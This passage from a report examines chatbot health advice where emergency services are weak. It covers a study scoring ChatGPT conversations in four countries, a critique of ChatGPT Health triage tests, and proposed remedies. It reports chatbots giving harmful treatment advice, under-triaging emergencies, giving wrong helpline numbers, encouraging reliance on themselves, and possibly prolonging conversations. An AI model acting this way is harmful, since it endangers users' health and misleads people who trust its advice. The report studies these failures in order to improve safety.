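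Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated how likely each of ChatGPT's replies was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and how good the safeguards were, then gave the reply an overall score from 1 to 7. A conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk.

One of the researchers also read a sample of 100 health conversations from each country and coded what was wrong in the high-risk ones. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

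| Country | Health conversations | High-risk | Coded high-risk cases with a missing referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 19 of 31 |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 14 of 27 |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 7 of 36 |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 16 of 34 |

A referral was missing in 56 of the 128 coded cases, meaning that ChatGPT either went beyond what it could safely answer without sending the user to a professional or understated the urgency of a problem. If the coded cases are typical, about 4% of health conversations in Nigeria and 12% to 13% in the other three countries were high-risk and lacked a proper referral. Most of these conversations were probably not emergencies, and the counts are too small to rank the countries with confidence.

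The other common fault was incorrect or harmful advice, which the study reports in 61 of the 128 cases, although its percentages for the four countries work out to only 52 cases. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. A case could have several faults, and about a quarter of the cases involved a harmful treatment, about a quarter an unsafe diagnosis, and about a quarter encouragement of unhealthy behaviour or reliance on the chatbot.

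The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but individual replies may not have become more dangerous. The worst reply sets a conversation's score, so a longer conversation has more chances to be scored high-risk, and the researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer. They also suggest newer models may refuse less often.

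The researcher who read the 128 high-risk conversations found a concrete problem in every one, which is some evidence that the AI judge's warnings were justified. But this check could not show how many dangerous replies the judge had marked as safe. The scores also describe possible harm, not confirmed harm, because nobody followed up with the users.

The paid online sample probably also includes few people who live far from a clinic or have no phone of their own.

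The study has no comparison group from a rich country, so it can't show that ChatGPT gives worse advice in India than in Germany. To test this, researchers would need to collect German histories in the same way and score them with the same judge. Even then, a reply could score well by recommending a doctor the user couldn't reach, because the scoring doesn't check what care is nearby.

### The ChatGPT Health triage result

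*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports that ChatGPT Health, the health product OpenAI launched in January 2026, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a patient needs. The figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote 60 medical scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each scenario and collected 960 responses. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport.

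The 52% covers only a small part of that total. It represents 33 of 64 responses, according to Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Immediate emergency care was the single correct answer in only four of the 60 scenarios, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of these four in their basic versions.

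The original prompt also required the model to choose an answer from A to D without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same scenarios to six other models in several formats.

| Format | Under-triage in the four emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |

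In every free answer that counted as under-triage, the model had advised same-day care. The scale had no same-day option, so the judges counted this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they had to check or report.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. Pulse reports that OpenAI made a similar point in its reply to the study, saying that the test does not reflect how people usually use the product. Still, for a patient whose breathing is failing, care "today" could be too late. According to Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case and still advised waiting.

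The researchers also found that the chatbot's alerts for the 988 line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

In the four emergencies, the correct answer stayed the same even when the patient had no transport. A chatbot could therefore get full marks by telling someone to go to an emergency department without helping them work out how to get there.

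### When no ambulance will come

"Call an ambulance" is good advice in London or Warsaw, partly because the person who answers can explain what to do until the crew arrives. In Khartoum, the call may go unanswered, and the caller may be unable to recharge their phone.

First-aid training for ordinary people is a better model for such places, because it starts with what someone can do before professional help arrives. In several African countries with few ambulances, programmes train taxi drivers and other members of the public to control bleeding and take injured people to hospital themselves. A chatbot could likewise help people deal with the immediate danger first, then find transport and somewhere to go.

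First aid for heavy bleeding from a limb starts with firm, continuous pressure on the wound. For a seizure, it starts with moving hard objects away from the person, putting nothing in their mouth, and turning them on their side once the shaking stops. These steps are the same everywhere, so a chatbot can give them before the user says where they are. Someone in London can follow them with the emergency operator on speakerphone.

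First aid is much less useful for the overdose. If the painkillers contain paracetamol, the person may feel well for a day or more while the drug damages their liver. Hospital treatment works best within hours, and nothing at home can replace it. The most useful thing to tell the person in Khartoum may be that they need treatment soon, even if they feel fine.

The chatbot should also ask what the person took and when, urge them to get a neighbour or relative to stay with them, and ask whether anyone nearby knows which hospital is open. Sudan's volunteer networks may have more recent information than any website. If the chatbot cannot confirm that a hospital is open, it should say so, because the person may be able to cross the city only once.

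A chatbot could tell a Sudanese user to call an ambulance, then explain what to do if nobody answers or the crew cannot come. It should not assume that every Sudanese user lacks an ambulance, because this could stop someone in a safer city from calling a working service.

More detailed instructions also give the model more chances to make a mistake. About a quarter of the high-risk cases from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan already involved harmful treatment advice, and models write worst in some of the languages spoken where services are weakest. Short first-aid instructions that clinicians and native speakers have checked in advance would be safer than instructions the model writes anew for each reply.

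### Possible remedies

A helpline directory lets one organisation update phone numbers for many chatbots, which is safer than relying on a model's memory. Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, frequently gave wrong numbers to a tester posing as a suicidal user. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT kept giving an outdated number instead of 988. That mistake was relatively harmless because the old American number still works, but someone who calls a closed helpline may reach no one.

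A directory of crisis lines can list only services that exist. Befrienders Worldwide, one of the networks that Hart recommends, has helplines in 48 countries, about a quarter of the world's countries. Crisis lines are also not ambulance services, so a directory of them is little use to someone whose child is bleeding. To use a link to a website, people need a working connection and a page in a language they can read.

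Some developers make their own lists of local resources. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a depression-screening chatbot that interrupts the session when it detects certain keywords and shows resources for the user's country. Users in the UK get a phone line and a text service, while users in China get the names of major psychiatric hospitals. Such a list is easy to check, but somebody has to add every country and keep the entries current.

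Looking up a user's location from their internet address is fast and spares a frightened person a question. It would probably work for the users in London and Warsaw. But it would send an Iranian whose VPN runs through the Netherlands to Dutch services, and it would give the man in Toronto a Canadian ambulance number for his mother in Khartoum. A chatbot can reduce the harm from such errors by naming the country beside each number and asking the user to correct it if it is wrong.

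**Asking the user.** Experts who spoke to Hart said asking for the location first would have been better than giving a wrong number. Chatbots may need specific training to ask. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared how therapists and chatbots from May 2024 responded to the same two scripted scenarios. The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average and the chatbots 3.4 times, while the chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists. Newer models may behave differently.

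Asking a question takes time, however, and the user's connection may fail before they can answer. In an emergency, the chatbot should give the urgent first-aid steps and ask the question in the same reply. It should also ask where the person in danger is, because the user may be somewhere else.

**Giving first aid advice before a referral** is the only one of these remedies that can still help when the chatbot doesn't know the location and no service is available. It would help most with bleeding, seizures and choking, and least with an overdose or a birth that needs surgery.

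**Handing the conversation to a person.** A company could have its own clinicians contact users at risk. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* studied such a system with English-speaking users in the United States, all employed and insured. Offering it in Khartoum would require Arabic-speaking staff who were available at all hours and knew which local services were open.

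Some people will not use even a correct referral. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, who work for the crisis service Crisis Text Line, argue that providing a number is only a minimum. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists the handoff to human care among the challenges companies still face, especially when users would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

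The most promising combination is first aid in the first reply, a stated guess at the user's location, phone numbers from a maintained list, and a plan for what to do if nobody answers. Local researchers in London, Warsaw and Khartoum could test this by sending a chatbot the same messages and checking every service it names. They should arrange the calls with the operators beforehand to avoid blocking a line someone needs. For each service, they would record whether anyone answered, which languages the staff spoke, and whether a person at the user's location could have reached it in time.
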